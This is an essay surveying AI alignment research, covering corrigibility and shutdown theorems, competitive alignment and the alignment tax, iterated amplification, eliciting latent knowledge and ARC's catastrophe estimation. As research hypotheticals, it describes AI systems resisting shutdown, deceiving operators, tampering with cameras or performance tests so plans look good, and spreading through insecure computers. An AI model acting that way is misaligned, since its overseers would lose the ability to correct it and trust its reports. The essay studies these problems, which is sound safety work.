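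Later researchers tried measuring changes in an agent's abilities instead of physical changes. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* describes one such method, attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent when an action changes its ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. The goal people intend is hard to write down, but it probably correlates with many others, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue those probably preserves its ability to pursue the intended one. The penalty is still measured against a baseline such as inaction, and Armstrong's backup problem came from that comparison.

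**Mild optimization.** A low-impact system might still take extreme measures to reduce its impact by tiny amounts. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes a system that does a task reasonably well and then stops trying. Capping the reward doesn't achieve this. An AI that scores 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise still prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, and might convert all the matter it can reach into pink cars to gain the difference. A "satisficer", which accepts any plan whose chance of success is above a threshold such as 0.95, doesn't need such extreme plans but could still choose one. For example, it might replace itself with a system that maximises, since that would also clear the threshold and might be the easiest plan.

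Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" is a partial answer. It picks at random from, say, the best 1 percent of the outcomes that some baseline behaviour would produce. No outcome can become more than a hundred times as likely as it was under the baseline, so a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance rises to at most one in ten thousand. Unlike a satisficer, a quantilizer isn't indifferent between turning itself into a maximiser and meeting its goal in other ways. But the same bound applies to good outcomes, so if the baseline behaviour almost never saves the world, a quantilizer will almost never save it either. That is a problem if the machine is meant to perform a pivotal act.

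A more general worry is that any agent with a utility function will stop making random choices as it gets smarter, since some single action is usually best. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* describes a kind of agent that would keep making them however smart it became. A commenter who liked the idea objected that most of the difficulty is hidden in its assumption of a limit on how far the agent's estimate of value can be from the true value.

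**Conservative concepts.** The AI learns a category that is simple and also includes as little as possible. Suppose it learns that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but "odd numbers from 3 to 19" is nearly as simple and excludes far more numbers, so the AI would choose the second. An AI that learned what a burrito is this way from twenty examples would make a twenty-first that closely resembles them, and so would avoid making a poisonous one without having seen one. Taylor et al. (2016) included the problem in a research agenda for machine learning, asking how to train a classifier to exclude highly atypical cases.

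Developers could extend the same caution to plans, so that the AI cooks burritos instead of assembling them with nanotechnology. This works badly for a pivotal act, because there are no safe examples of one for the AI to stay close to. A tight boundary also doesn't solve the strawberry-and-button problem, since a narrow concept can still be about the button rather than the strawberry.

**Limits on modeling minds.** The AI in Arbital's example of the fifty uploaded researchers is a "behaviorist genie", which is allowed to model minds using only a few approved kinds of model. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* gives several reasons for this limit. An AI that can't model its programmers in detail can't easily manipulate them, and it won't create and destroy conscious beings inside its simulations of people. It would also find self-improvement somewhat harder.

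To enforce the ban, developers need a reliable way to detect when the AI starts to model a person, including when it models something that people only partly influence. If human monitors have to approve each new subject, an AI that takes up a new one every second will overwhelm them. A commenter thought that people would never accept such a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. The commenter also doubted that the ban would help much, because an AI that is safe only until it thinks about people has a deep flaw that will probably cause trouble some other way.

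### The cost of asking people

Christiano raised a related objection to genies in a discussion under the task AGI article. He argued that a genie that needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision soon becomes impractical. If those people need advice from AIs, which in turn need people for their own decisions, human effort can grow exponentially.

He proposed a modified version, the pseudo-genie, which asks a person only occasionally. The rest of the time it predicts what the person would say and acts on that. He argued that it could fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly or if the original genie was already unsafe. He thought most wrong predictions would be harmless, because an AI doesn't need a full account of human values to predict that its user won't give instructions that lead to the user's death.

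Yudkowsky (2015) replied that this holds only if nothing else goes wrong. A person who answers the hundredth question without having seen the previous ninety-nine may behave differently from one who saw them all. He also imagined an important remark that people make about once in a hundred rounds. An AI that made the best prediction for each round would predict silence every time, and leaving the remark out of all hundred rounds could be a disaster. The two came close to agreeing that an AI able to predict people reliably could do without most of the consultation. But Yudkowsky argued that the AIs he would want people to build first could not predict people that well. A behaviorist genie could hardly do it at all, so the restriction meant to make it safe would also keep it dependent on slow human decisions. That dependence may be tolerable for a single task, but it would be crippling in competition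 with unaligned systems.

### What the research produced

All of these designs rely on people being able to stop the system. The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues, tried to define mathematically an agent that would let them. The agent has a goal and a shutdown button. It should shut down when somebody presses the button, without trying to prevent or cause the press, and it should build the same behaviour into any successor. Simply rewarding shutdown fails, because the agent will cause the press if shutting down gives it more reward than its task, and prevent the press if the task gives it more. The paper also examined a correction that makes the two equally valuable to the agent. The agent then has no reason to block the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working, and it may build a successor without one. None of the proposals met every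 requirement.

MIRI later moved to other ideas. In 2020 it announced that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. It had kept most of that work private, so outsiders can't easily judge what it tried. A staff member later gave a milder account, which Yudkowsky and Soares had not reviewed, saying that the research had produced some results but too slowly to matter before AGI arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no new direction promising enough to spend their own time on.

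Other researchers have since produced formal results on the shutdown problem, some of them discouraging. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a theorem that Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 about an agent that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. The agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and don't depend on which other options are available. If such an agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, it will reliably prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button itself. One way to avoid both outcomes is to give the agent no preference between the two. An agent with incomplete preferences can decline to rank two options even after somebody makes one of them slightly better, whereas an agent that considered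 them exactly equal would then prefer the improved one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats incomplete preferences as a condition of safety.

Another approach makes the AI unsure what people want, so that it treats a person's decision to switch it off as useful information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that limits this approach. When an AI has private information, it may resist shutdown even if it is aligned, because it can expect the person to switch it off by mistake. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the approach to several agents and obtains corrigible behaviour in some cases, depending on what the agents believe about the game and about how rational the human is.

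*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a more positive result, a method for turning an ordinary goal into one that leads the agent to accept updates. Each of the agent's choices includes whether to accept an update. The agent scores an action by the long-run value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused the update, and adds a small bonus, δ, if the agent actually accepts. It ignores all later reward. Accepting therefore always scores slightly higher than refusing, and using resources to avoid an update only lowers the score. The method requires that the agent be able to refuse an update without giving anything up. It also specifies a goal without guaranteeing that training will instil it.

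*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks separate values in strict order, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh deference to people. This guarantees corrigibility in a single round of a game with an off switch and bounds the chance of failure over many rounds. But if an attacker can modify the agent arbitrarily, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever violate the conditions for corrigibility.

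None of this work comes close to the kind of system a pivotal act would need. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), nobody has demonstrated architectural constraints that a superintelligent agent could not get around. An agent that valued accepting its constraints would be corrigible, but giving it that value would require solving the alignment problem.

Christiano thinks MIRI's failure is weak evidence about whether corrigibility is possible. In his June 2022 reply, he argued that society had spent very little effort on alignment, and that MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He concluded that people mostly don't know how hard alignment is. The later results give him some support, because researchers elsewhere found constructions that work in simplified settings. But they don't address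 Yudkowsky's other reason for pessimism, which doesn't depend on MIRI's record. He argues that accepting shutdown conflicts with the reasoning that makes a system capable, so training a weak system to accept it doesn't ensure that a strong one will.

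## The case for aiming at competitive alignment

When Yudkowsky asked what an aligned AI should do, Christiano's answer was roughly most of what people do now, from running factories and armies to awarding grants. The restrictions that might make an AI safe enough for a single task would leave it nearly useless for this range of work.

Christiano describes the good outcome as "like humans but faster". In that world, armies would still deter attacks and courts would still settle disputes, but machines would do most of the work and changes that used to take decades would take a few years.

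Christiano sets different standards for aligned AI in different jobs. AI that runs factories and armies has to perform about as well as unaligned AI would, because it has rivals. AI that works on alignment, or on safety agreements between developers, should perform as well as the underlying machine-learning technology allows. AI in government has to help people through the alignment problem and the other risks that will come up quickly in a faster-moving world.

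One commenter on the 2022 exchange doubted that such general usefulness would make anyone safer. Better hardware and coding assistance would also help people build a misaligned AI, so the commenter thought that AI would have to be more useful for alignment than for dangerous work. Christiano replied that it is enough if AI speeds up good developments as much as it speeds up dangerous technology. He expects AI to be able to automate his own job as well as the jobs of people who make AI more capable. Equal acceleration would preserve the present balance between good developments and dangerous technology, which is reassuring only if that balance is good. Christiano himself says that society has put very little effort into alignment so far, so equal acceleration is a bare minimum.

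### Why aligned AI has to keep up

Christiano favours a relative standard because of competition. He told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure is in some sense the only reason there is a problem. If everyone's property were perfectly secure, a cautious person could keep some land and resources and take as long as they liked to understand AI before using it. In reality, whoever develops technology faster ends up with more of the resources, most of which nobody has claimed yet. But he guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain even without rivals, because many people would still deploy AI as soon as it was practical in order to be richer next year.

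In his 2021 interview with Filan, he gave a related reason. Once AI is by far the most efficient way to get work done, people who distrust it have no comparable alternative. He imagined ten billion humans alongside a hundred billion AI systems of human ability, which do almost all the work and run most of the armies. If those systems want something different from what people want, people can no longer remove them. An aligned AI therefore has to get the work before that point, which will be hard if it is much worse at the job.

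Developers face a trade-off between the most effective AI and the AI most reliably on people's side. They can agree to accept less effective AI, or researchers can try to remove the trade-off, which is the aim of competitive alignment. This aim is attractive because it would work even if developers were selfish, hurried and on bad terms with each other, as long as they preferred to keep control of their AI.

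### What counts as competitive

Christiano calls his goal intent alignment because it concerns only what a system is trying to do. An intent-aligned system can still make mistakes. He judges whether aligned systems are competitive by comparing them with AI that may be unaligned. The further they fall short of that benchmark, the stronger the pressure on everyone to give up on alignment and accept the risk.

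Christiano finds it useful to have a particular algorithm in mind as the benchmark. In 2018 he described one that trains three components together. The first learns to predict what the system will observe after it acts. The second learns to predict how people would score a sequence of actions and predicted observations. The third searches for sequences with high scores, in the style of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Christiano thinks that with very powerful networks such a system might decisively outcompete humans. It would also be dangerous, because the search would select whatever looks good to the people giving the scores, and tampering with the cameras may be easier than improving the world. He wants a variant that is nearly as good as this system and doesn't do anything terrible.

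A benchmark like this makes "competitive" testable. If the safe variant needs ten times as many human judgements, or plans noticeably worse, anyone can see how far it falls short. But the real rivals may use some other algorithm. Christiano argued in 2016 that this is a smaller problem than it seems. He saw a more than 10 percent chance that people will build AGI without any fundamentally new ideas, and he expected that even a newer kind of AGI would probably use many of the same techniques.

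"Competitive" can also mean two different things, which Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, separates:

- Training competitiveness concerns the cost of building the system. A training procedure has it if a team, or a group of teams, with a reasonable lead could afford the procedure without throwing away the whole lead.
- Performance competitiveness concerns the finished system. A proposal has it if the resulting AI would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do, such as filling the economic roles they want AGI to fill.

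A proposal can succeed on one count and fail on the other. One team might deploy a model only after inspecting it for signs of deception. The models that pass may be excellent, but if training rarely produces one transparent enough to pass, the team will use up its lead while it waits. Another team might train a system cheaply in an artificial environment that rewards honesty and cooperation, but the system might not learn much of the work people wanted done.

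A training method's cost has to be compared with that of methods that can produce equally capable systems. Hubinger makes this point about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. Reinforcement learning can cost much more than training a model to predict text. But if predicting text can never produce a powerful system, its lower cost doesn't put developers who use reinforcement learning at a disadvantage.

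Hubinger's definition of training competitiveness is looser than Christiano's goal, because it allows the leading team to use part of its lead on safety. Christiano wants methods that people could use even with rivals close behind. AI Impacts reports that he cares more than MIRI does about aligned AI matching unaligned AI. But Hubinger, who worked at MIRI when he wrote his overview, shares the concern. He considers a proposal to do nothing just as unacceptable as an unsafe one, for the same reason that Yudkowsky dismisses the sponge. Someone who wants a pivotal act can care about competitiveness too, since one way Hubinger thinks a competitive system might reduce the danger is by giving its owners a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power for one actor to impose its will on all others.

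### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is what developers give up to build an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* warns that the word "tax" can mislead, because it covers developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance as well as money. If there is no tax, the aligned system performs just as well and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. If alignment destroys all of the system's performance, people must choose between unaligned AI and no AI. The article expects the truth to lie between these extremes.

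Christiano distinguishes paying the tax from reducing it. According to *Alignment tax*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, people can get the tax paid by persuading individual developers to bear it or by helping groups of developers coordinate. They can reduce it by making existing algorithms easier to align or by prioritizing the development of algorithms that already are. For example, a company pays the tax when it delays a product for six months of safety work, and a researcher reduces it by finding a way to get the same assurance in one month.

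Reducing the alignment tax has a lasting effect, because once somebody has published a method with a lower tax, careless developers can use it as easily as careful ones. Accepting the tax works only if every important developer is willing to make the sacrifice, and to make it again with each new generation of systems. But developers can start accepting it today, whereas nobody knows how far research can reduce it.

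How tolerable a tax of 10 percent is depends on whether the loss happens once or compounds, as a simple calculation illustrates. The calculation and its numbers do not come from Christiano or the other researchers named here.

Suppose that people with aligned AI start with 90 percent of the world's resources, and a rival coalition with unaligned AI has the other 10 percent. Both sides reinvest everything and grow exponentially. With a 10 percent tax, the aligned side doubles its resources only nine times while the rival doubles its own ten times. The ratio of the aligned side's resources to the rival's starts at 9 and falls to 9 × 2<sup>−0.1*n*</sup> after the rival has doubled *n* times. After 20 doublings it is 2.25, so the aligned side holds about 69 percent of the total. The two sides are equal after about 32 doublings, or after about 6 if the tax is 50 percent.

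| Tax on growth | Aligned share after 10 rival doublings | Aligned share after 20 | Doublings until the sides are equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 90% | Never |
| 2% | 89% | 87% | 158 |
| 10% | 82% | 69% | 32 |
| 25% | 61% | 22% | 13 |
| 50% | 22% | 1% | 6 |

The calculation assumes that the tax stays constant, that the aligned side is otherwise just as good at turning resources into more resources, and that neither side attacks, regulates, robs or trades with the other. It also treats money, chips, energy and political influence as one quantity. Each of these assumptions is false. Some make the calculation too pessimistic about the aligned side, since a coalition with 90 percent of everything would be unlikely to do nothing while a hostile rival doubled its wealth thirty times. Another makes it too optimistic, since a rival might be able to do terrible damage long before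 it owned half the world.

Much also depends on whether the alignment tax compounds. If alignment took a tenth of the aligned side's resources once, and both sides then grew at the same rate, the aligned share would fall from 90 to 89 percent and stay there. The danger comes from a handicap that compounds, such as a system being worse at research or investment. A fixed addition to the cost of one training run is closer to the harmless one-time loss. Over a long contest, a shortfall in performance can therefore matter more than a higher price for training.

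How long a doubling takes is also uncertain. Christiano told Filan that the cost of getting the same work out of an AI system halves in roughly a year. If resources doubled at that pace, the sides would be equal after about three decades with a 10 percent tax, and after about six years with a 50 percent tax. That pace may be too fast for today's economy, because cheaper AI doesn't double everything else a society owns. Christiano expects growth to speed up greatly by the time AI does most of the work, so the same pace may be too slow for that economy.

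### Lowering the risk without a decisive act

The purpose of keeping up with unaligned AI is to reduce the risk it poses. Yudkowsky argues for a pivotal act on the grounds that an aligned system has to do something about the next developer, who may be less careful. Christiano responds in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act is misguided. He thinks aligned AI can greatly reduce this risk through several ordinary kinds of work, none of which has to be decisive.

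The first is alignment research. If today's aligned systems help researchers find a more efficient way to align the next, more capable generation, that generation can then help with the one after it. The tax falls as the systems improve, so careless developers have less to gain by skipping the safety work. No one ever has to align a system vastly stronger than all the earlier ones. Whether AI can contribute enough before it becomes dangerous is a separate dispute, and this part of the plan fails if it can't.

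Aligned AI could also provide convincing evidence of the danger. For instance, it might help researchers show that a popular training method produces systems that deceive their operators once the systems are capable enough. A developer who doubted the general argument would find it harder to dismiss a failure in their own product. This seems the weakest of Christiano's mechanisms, given his doubts that people will agree about the risk in time or respond sensibly if they do. A demonstration would help most if the few companies able to build such systems were paying attention, even if the wider public was not.

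Finally, aligned AI can use up the "free energy", meaning easy opportunities to gain power or resources, that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow explosively. For example, a single very capable AI released into today's world might break into millions of insecure computers, copy itself and use the stolen computing power to become stronger still. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that the first human-level AI probably won't be able to do this, because much less intelligent systems will already have taken over every computer that was easy to take over. That AI won't find a huge windfall profit either, since other systems almost as good will have been looking for the same profit.

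If criminals' AI systems take over the insecure computers first, a later unaligned AI will find less to steal, but the world will hardly be safer. The mechanism protects people only if aligned systems take most of the opportunities, or close them off by repairing the software. To do that, they must be widespread and about as capable as their rivals, so this part of Christiano's case depends directly on a low alignment tax. It also depends on fairly smooth progress, because a system much more intelligent than everything before it may find opportunities that earlier systems could not have noticed and so left open.

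One participant in the 2022 exchange used the idea of free energy to argue against advocates of a pivotal act. If powerful AI arrives in a world already shaped by slightly less powerful AI, the easy ways to gain an overwhelming advantage will be gone, including for well-meaning developers. A developer who wanted to perform a pivotal act would then need a system that could compete with all the others. On this view, both research targets require competitiveness, unless one system can leap far ahead of the rest.

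Many partial measures can add up. For example, if ten measures each removed a fifth of the remaining risk, only about 11 percent of the original risk would be left. None would count as pivotal in Arbital's sense, because each would change the odds too little. But this calculation assumes that the measures fail independently, and they would not if an AI were intelligent enough to defeat all of them at once, as Yudkowsky fears. Christiano expects the early dangerous systems to be much less powerful than that. He argues that by the time an AI can easily overpower humanity with nanotechnology, weaker systems will either have killed people in some more boring way or have radically advanced human research and development.

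### If full competitiveness is out of reach

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can build aligned AI that matches unaligned AI. He is probably right about the strictest version of that goal, which is a general method for turning any AI into an aligned one that is just as efficient, with a small, fixed amount of extra work. One participant in an online discussion of Christiano's research thought it obvious that no such method exists.

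Christiano answers this kind of pessimism in two ways. First, he points out that a claim of impossibility has to rule out every method anybody might ever invent, so it is as hard to justify as a claim that nobody can break into a certain computer system. Second, he thinks people would benefit from learning that the problem is insoluble, because they would know that they could not quickly catch up on alignment after building AGI and had to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. Strong evidence that the problem is insoluble might persuade AI researchers to take a different approach or to discuss such coordination seriously.

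The same sceptical participant objected that even if researchers found a design that resisted every attempt at alignment, and could explain why, people who wanted to go ahead would assume that some other design was both competitive and safe. That is a fair objection, but a negative result would still be useful if it concerned the design most developers were using, because governments would then know what to restrict first.

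Research on competitive alignment can produce a wide range of partial results between complete success and proof that it is impossible. In the calculation above, halving the tax doubles the number of doublings before the rival catches up, whether the tax falls from 50 percent to 25 or from 10 percent to 5, so every reduction delays the rival. By contrast, a system with half the ability that a pivotal act requires may achieve nothing.

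Christiano thinks partial success could be worth something even if many of the world's AI systems are unaligned. He told 80,000 Hours that if 10 percent of powerful AI systems are aligned, his default guess is that people get about 10 percent of the value they would get if all were. He expects AI systems will be good at bargaining, and that the weaker side in a conflict will usually make concessions instead of fighting a war. He stressed that he didn't hold this view strongly. It relies on unaligned systems honouring their bargains with a weaker party, and on equal capability giving some real protection, which Bensinger and others dispute.

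Governments can use rules and agreements to make unaligned AI more expensive, which can offset part of the tax that research fails to remove. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* compares this to environmental and consumer protection, where companies had to pay to prevent pollution and unsafe products, and behaving better became the sensible business decision. In the calculation, a rule that slowed the unaligned side's growth by 5 percent would cancel half of a 10 percent tax and move the point of equality from about 32 doublings to about 63.

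Without such rules, an agreement among all developers to use weaker but safer systems would be unstable, as Christiano described in 2016. Any developer could gain an advantage by breaking it, and if unaligned systems were powerful enough, a few defectors might quickly overtake the honest majority. He thought society would probably cope, but with a significant risk of failure. The risk would be greatest if AI progress was surprisingly fast, alignment was surprisingly hard or international relations were already tense.

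The agreement Christiano has in mind would hold every developer to the same safety standard, so that nobody could gain by cutting corners. He thinks trust alone could not support it, except perhaps among Western companies whose staff already know each other well. Otherwise it would need monitoring, which is difficult because a company can hardly prove to a competitor that it is following the rules without revealing enough for the competitor to copy its research. Even if it shows all the code running on its computers, the competitor can't be sure that the real work isn't happening elsewhere.

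One solution is for each company to admit inspectors whom the other trusts, while trying to keep most of its research secret. The other is to share the results, but the companies then have to agree on how to divide the benefits and perhaps compensate whoever was ahead. Sharing is harder if, say, the United States and China each believe they are ahead, and easier if each believes it is behind. A small alignment tax would make either arrangement easier to maintain. A developer who can gain only a few percent by cheating has little reason to build a secret laboratory, and if inspectors miss one, they have longer to find it before it matters.

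## How competitive alignment guides daily research

In 2021 Christiano described his research as trying to break his own ideas. He thinks of an algorithm that might produce aligned AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it goes wrong. In some stories the system strategically deceives people and resists correction, which he calls egregious misalignment. In others it is merely uncompetitive. If he finds either kind of story, he drops the algorithm and looks for another.

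Christiano wants an algorithm that works however the facts about neural networks turn out, so he rejects one as soon as he finds a coherent story in which it fails, even an unlikely one. This is a much higher standard than working in practice, but he thinks it may make the research easier. He can invent a failure much faster than he could build and study a system, and he can use toy cases that are simpler than anything in reality.

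If he can't think of a failure, he makes the algorithm more detailed, because a precise proposal is easier to attack. If every algorithm he knows looks doomed, he fills in the details of the failure stories to see whether any of them contradicts something known about the world. He would be satisfied with an explanation of why every algorithm fails, or with a precise algorithm that nobody could break, though the algorithm would still need a great deal of experimental work. He put the chance of finding an algorithm that seems to work at 25 to 50 percent.

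Theoretical computer scientists also design for the worst case, but they can specify it completely. Nobody can do that with a story about the future, so alignment researchers have to judge whether it is plausible. Christiano compares this to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers had no exact definitions of secrecy and instead told stories about how somebody might learn a secret. The comparison is encouraging, but cryptographers eventually found exact definitions. Until alignment researchers do too, critics may fail to break an algorithm only because they have run out of ideas.

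Requiring the AI to be competitive keeps this game from being too easy. Otherwise, a researcher could avoid almost any failure story by letting the AI do less, and even Yudkowsky's sponge would count as a solution.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano starts from the benchmark he described in 2018, which searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Suppose developers use such a system to design a computing cluster. It might find a plan that opens a security hole through configuration files and sends a harmless-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. The attacker then corrupts the tests that measure the cluster's performance. The people scoring the plan see what looks like an excellent cluster and give the plan the highest score.

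Developers could prevent this by accepting only plans that they fully understand, but competitiveness rules that out. If plans too complicated for people to follow work much better, somebody will build the system that uses them. The people doing the scoring therefore have to get better at it, and iterated amplification is a way of helping them. It proceeds in rounds:

1. A person takes a hard question, such as whether the cluster design is safe, and splits it into easier ones, such as what each configuration file does.
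2. Copies of the current AI answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. Developers train a new AI to give the combined answer directly.
4. The new AI becomes the assistant in the next round, so the person can take on harder questions.

In Christiano's failure story for amplification, an AI learns to predict videos by gradient descent, which automatically adjusts a network to lower its loss. This produces a very good model of the physical world, which also predicts events off camera, such as what code is running on a computer. These predictions are economically valuable and have no close substitute. But the search that found the model was far too large to divide into questions for a person and some assistants, so amplification cannot reproduce or check the model.

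If the developers refuse to use a model they can't check, they are safe but uncompetitive. If they trust it, the system may find a plan that leads, through events off camera, to tampering with the cameras. Christiano counts both outcomes as failures. Someone preparing a pivotal act could refuse to use the model if the task didn't need it, much as Arbital's behaviorist genie works without detailed models of people. The problem therefore rules out amplification as a competitive method but only limits what it could do for a pivotal act.

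Christiano next considered imitative generalization, which searches only among models that a person can understand with AI help, and picks one that lets the person predict well. He imagined it failing with an AI that models the world as atoms and reads its training videos from the simulated atoms of the computer that stores them. Facts about how atoms make up people would make such a model longer without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out. This story contradicted itself, because a computer can't run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes the computer. A milder version, in which the AI's concepts are less extreme than atoms but still foreign to people, didn't have this problem, and he went back to improving or replacing the method.

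### The price of imitating people

Amplification may also need a lot of resources because it relies on imitation. The alignment researcher who prefers the phrase "AI defense system" to "pivotal act" argues that imitating people well enough to do a task is harder than doing the task. Training a language model to predict human text penalises it for every mismatch, including in style and the choice of British or American spelling, even if the user only wants a correct fact. If people often make a certain mistake, training may even reward the model for making it too. An agent aimed directly at the task can ignore all this and should need far fewer resources.

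Developers can begin with imitation and then add reinforcement learning, as they routinely do with language models. The critic answers that imitation seemed safe because the AI was simulating people. In the critic's view, once rewards have reshaped the AI into a powerful agent, it no longer simulates people, and developers again face the usual problems of specifying the right objective and getting the system to adopt it.

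One reply is that developers who ignore alignment also train their models on human text first, so imitation puts nobody at a disadvantage. A careful developer's disadvantage depends on how much it loses by restricting the reinforcement learning that follows. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which predates the criticism, Christiano gave about even odds that imitating human thought would be economically competitive by the time AI transforms the world. He also pointed out that many techniques fall between copying each step of a person's reasoning and rewarding whatever gets results. He is most hopeful about reinforcement learning in which the reward function gets smarter in parallel with the agent. Amplification could supply such a reward, since the person and the assistants can score work as well as produce it.

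This answers the charge that any reinforcement learning eliminates the safety, but it does not show that enough safety remains. An agent that learns from its overseers' scores still has a reason to do what looks good to them. At even odds, there is also a large chance that imitation can't keep up, and the critic suspected that such doubts partly motivated Christiano's next project.

### The diamond in the vault

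That project tries to get honest answers from a system that does not imitate anyone. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate. As in the 2018 benchmark, the AI that operates it uses a predictor to forecast the camera's video, then chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. It may therefore swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

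If the predictor correctly forecasts a video of a diamond that is no longer there, its calculations must represent the tampering somewhere. Christiano and his co-authors want to train an additional part, the reporter, to use those calculations to report whether the diamond is still in the room. They require the solution to be competitive, so training may use only about as much computation as the unaligned benchmark, and the finished system must run about as fast and do its original job about as well when nobody is asking it questions. A "builder" proposes training methods, and a "breaker" looks for a case that defeats each one.

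The builder first suggests training the reporter on situations simple enough for people to know the answers, and hoping that it stays honest in harder ones. The breaker describes two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, and the training data contains no such cases. If the people labelling the data make a mistake, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistake.

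Next, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result truthfully. Suppose a person could find a hundred software flaws in the camera system. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer checks three others and notices nothing, so a reporter that imitates the observer now gives wrong answers. But a reporter that checks all hundred flaws would pass the test and still miss an attack that uses a physical principle no human knows.

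The breaker defeated the builder's first two proposals on safety alone. The third proposal is to use AI assistants, trained by a method such as amplification, to speed up science until people understand everything the predictor does. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope. The proposal still fails, because gradient descent may be a much more efficient way to learn than science. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, predicts how proteins fold, but a system that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does might need far more computing power to train. A developer with unlimited computing power could train such a system, and people would then know enough to label the difficult cases, so the proposal is ruled out only by the requirement that alignment methods be competitive.

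The builder could instead spend the permitted budget on imitative generalization, searching for the changes to people's understanding that most improve their predictions. The breaker answers that the best model of the world may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could no longer label anything except the video itself. A team might recognise the right correspondence after studying the model for a few years. The researchers don't expect to have that much time, so they would use such a study only to define a correct answer, and would still need a faster way to find it.

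They then try to penalise the human simulator based on how it works. One idea is to favour simple reporters, since a translator needs only a dictionary while a simulator needs a whole model of a person. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets larger, until the simulator is the simpler of the two. Developers could avoid this by keeping the predictor small, but that would break the competitiveness conditions if a smaller predictor forecasts worse.

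A subtler penalty applies when the reporter waits for the last stages of the predictor's calculations. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a theft occurs, whereas a simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out what the camera will show. The breaker then invents a robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. At that early stage, it is uncertain whether the diamond will stay but certain that people will think it did. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will stay or that people will think it did answers quickly and scores well, but its answer is wrong.

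All of the strategies failed, though the researchers thought some of the penalties could still prove useful. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25 percent chance of progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. The critic of imitation later noted that the programme still had no complete solution by Christiano's own standards.

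### Estimating rare catastrophes

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the example of the diamond in the vault and asks how to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will really stay there from a prediction that somebody will make it appear to. The hope behind anomaly detection is that somebody who understands why a model normally does well can notice when it does well for a different reason. In the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher there says that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The center has mostly put this work on hold.

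In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* explains. Suppose developers have a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs, and they want to train a model until it almost never produces one. To do this, they need to know how often the model produces them. The ordinary method is to run the model on random inputs and count, but if a catastrophe happens once in a billion billion inputs, they will almost certainly never see one. Now suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a chance of one in a million. Somebody who knows this can measure the three chances separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10<sup>−18</sup>. Direct counting would take about 10<sup>18</sup> samples.

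Real networks won't divide so neatly, and the center does not expect people to understand their structure. It wants an algorithm that takes an explanation of the network, which may be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself, and deduces how the network behaves. Such an estimator is "mechanistic", meaning that it never assumes unseen cases resemble the ones it has seen. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred random inputs, although a simple argument from its structure suggests an average of 0. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator corrects its estimate for those hundred inputs only, unless its explanation contains a reason for the pattern. Likewise, it would not take a model's good behavior under observation as evidence that the model behaves well unobserved.

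The center believes that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling for the same computing time, a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. Averaging 1/ε<sup>2</sup> random samples gives an expected squared error of ε<sup>2</sup> times the variance of the outputs. Under the principle, every type of network has an estimator that, given a short enough explanation, achieves this error in about the same time, on average over randomly chosen questions. Researchers can check whether a particular algorithm meets this standard, but they had no such test for what a predictor "really knows".

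The main published result concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), with Christiano as one of two senior authors, presents an algorithm that estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The algorithm starts with the statistics of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. It tracks the means, the covariances (how pairs of values vary together) and, for greater accuracy, higher-order statistics that measure departures from a bell curve.

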